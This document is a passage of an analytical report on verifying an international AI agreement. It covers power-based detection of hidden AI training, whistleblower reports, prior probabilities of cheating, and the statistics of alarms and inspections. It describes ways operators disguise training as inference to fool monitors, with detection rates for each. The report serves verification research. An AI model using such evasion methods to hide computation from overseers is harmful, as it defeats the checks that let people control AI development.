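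The false-alarm probability cannot be calculated from the accuracy alone. Of the 930 recordings, 510 were of training and 420 of lawful work, and an error rate of 3 per cent is about 28 recordings. If all 28 were lawful work that the program labelled as training, the false-alarm probability was about 7 per cent, and if none were, it was zero. The base rate of training in the test was 55 per cent, far above any plausible rate of forbidden training.

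Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. The detection ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and the ranges for lost speed come from four models.

| Disguise | Detected by a program trained only on undisguised work | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
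| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Updating only a small part of the model, with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An extra rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The two set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

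*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, uses the chip's own sensors instead. Gargiulo and Kulp report that its average accuracy was 98.2 per cent over twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. An operator who controls the software can also forge the readings. The test set had 59 lawful workloads. Even if the program made no mistakes on them, the upper limit on its false-alarm probability would be about 5 per cent by the rule of three.

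The main difficulty is lawful work that resembles training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set three detection rules to give 1 per cent false alarms on ordinary inference, then applied them to five other non-training loads, all of which scored as training. One was inference with requests arriving in regular pulses, which all three rules flagged every time. If 2 per cent of lawful workloads were like this, the overall false-alarm probability would be about 3 per cent instead of 1.

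One decoy performs every step of training and then discards the result, so its power use looks the same as that of real training. A state that wanted to cheat could run such decoys at its lawful sites. Alarms would then be almost as common at those sites as at the forbidden one, and the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1.

Here too, the number of false alarms depends on the unit the probability applies to. Recording a chip continuously in five-second periods would produce 6.3 million recordings a year. With a false-alarm probability of one in a million per recording, an inspector would get about six false alarms a year from every chip. Inspectors would have to combine many recordings into one result, but this would not prevent false alarms from a lawful workload that looks like training, because it would look like training in every recording.

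### Whistleblower reports

Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. He proposes secure channels and large rewards, like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Scher works, considers a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear" because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

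There seem to be no published error rates for such reports. Employees might report permitted safety research that looks like forbidden work, or a confidential product they know little about. Some might have a grudge or want the reward. Suppose 20,000 researchers work under the agreement and 1 in 1,000 makes a mistaken report each year, for a total of 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret project and a 50 per cent chance that somebody reports it, about 1 report in 400 is true. A report with photographs and an address would deserve far more weight than the average one.

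A second source may not exist for research violations. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than 8 H100s to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

### Where could a prior come from?

An agreement limiting AI would have no history of compliance, so an inspector would have to borrow a prior probability of cheating from elsewhere. The nuclear record gives about 0.1 per cent a year for an average member of the NPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5 per cent annual probability of a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons, and mentions four clandestine efforts that came to light after 1991. If that 5 per cent covers the whole world, it comes to about 0.03 per cent for each of 185 states, but 2.5 per cent each if only two states could run a serious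 secret AI project.

Chip smuggling is closer to the subject. *5G CATS* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips. A year of smuggling at that rate would amount to 0.7 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips. In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a Californian server company on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

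These figures show that people can move chips on a scale that matters, but they are a poor base rate for treaty violations. The smugglers are private traders breaking an American rule that China never accepted. The total is unknown because investigators find only some cases.

The smuggling cases do show how late detection can come. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people over exports that allegedly began in October 2022, almost three years earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leading state that pauses its AI development while a rival secretly continues. The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the cheating and restart before the rival catches up. In the paper's model, a rival that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. A rival that first complies for a year needs 8.6 months, and one that complies for two years needs 5.7, because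 the supply of computing power keeps growing. A response that takes eight months is fast enough at first but too slow by the end of the second year. The gain from cheating therefore grows, and a prior probability of cheating based on the agreement's early years may be too low later.

As with nuclear programmes, the prior must also include projects that began in earlier years. A 1 per cent yearly chance of starting a project that stays hidden for three years gives a prior of about 3 per cent.

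### Who expects cheating, and who doesn't?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes the sceptics' case for a high prior probability of cheating, but rejects it. The sceptics think China could defeat any monitoring system that protects trade secrets, for example by faking workloads or extracting the secret keys from chips. Scher and Thiergart also design their measures against well-resourced states that try to evade them, but this is a planning assumption, not an estimate of how likely cheating is. A government that fears dangerous AI might still be tempted to cheat, because it may trust its own secret project more than its rival's.

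Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, expect more restraint. Mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and loss of control over AI would hurt both countries wherever the AI came from, so each has a reason to slow down. Other supporters of an agreement argue that cheating would achieve little. According to Rodriguez and Cox's podcast summary of the same US–China proposal, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

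Neither side has data. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many members of the proposal's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain. If cheating is as pointless as the team argues, it will be rare, and most alarms will be false.

### An example with 2,000 sites

Suppose an agreement covers 2,000 data centres and 0.5 per cent of them, or 10, are breaking it. A monitoring system has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.02, so the likelihood ratio is 45. It raises 9 true alarms and about 40 false ones, so the PPV is 18 per cent.

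Inspectors then visit every site with an alarm. They find evidence of a violation at 90 per cent of violating sites and wrongly appear to confirm one at 5 per cent of complying sites. The visits therefore appear to confirm about 8 of the 9 true alarms and 2 of the 40 false ones, which raises the probability of a violation at those sites to 80 per cent. If a visit finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

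With the losses assumed in the earlier examples, the right response to the alarm is to inspect, then make an accusation if the inspection confirms the alarm or drop the case if it finds nothing.

The result depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior for each site | Expected violations among 2,000 sites | Probability after an alarm | Probability after an inspection confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 0.05 | 0.1% | 2% |
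| 0.05% | 1 | 2% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 5% | 100 | 70% | 98% |

A prior of 0.5 per cent means that ten of the 2,000 sites are cheating at once. An inspector who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a single secret project somewhere among them should use the top row. In that row, an alarm is almost certainly false, and even a confirming inspection leaves the probability of cheating at 2 per cent. To reach about 50 per cent, the inspection would need a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent. That may be possible if inspectors can examine the chips and the records of what they computed, but a second look at the power readings would probably not achieve it.

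The false-alarm probability of 0.02 is also a guess. If lawful work that looks like training raised it to 0.10, the PPV for a prior of 0.5 per cent would be 4 per cent. A confirming inspection would raise the PPV to only 45 per cent.

### Would companies accept the inspections?

In the example, false alarms lead to about 40 visits to lawful sites a year. If the system checked each site monthly with the same false-alarm probability per check, there would be close to 480. A company with 100 sites would then average two false alarms a month.

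Choussat and Khoja think companies could tolerate far more intrusive arrangements. They propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and computing records. They write that most of these companies already record what employees do on their computers, and that rival governments can already steal many of the companies' secrets. They also say that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed a call for the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much larger step, and a company that expects some of its secrets to be stolen may still not want to reveal the others. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information and hinder innovation, and they look for methods that reveal only whether a rule has been kept.

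The company and the inspector also weigh the losses differently. Under the earlier loss figures, inspecting after an 18 per cent alarm is worthwhile if the visit causes a loss of less than about 6 units, which is more than half the harm of a false accusation. But the company bears much of the burden of the visit, while the benefit of catching a violator goes mainly to other states. Companies will therefore want a higher alarm threshold than the inspector does, and their governments may argue for one in the negotiations.

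Permanent inspectors would lower the cost of each check. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who already works at a data centre can check an alarm the same day, without a formal request that the company's customers and investors might read as an accusation. If that cut the cost of a check from 1 unit to 0.1, a check would be worth making whenever the probability of a violation was above 1.6 per cent, instead of 4.1 per cent.
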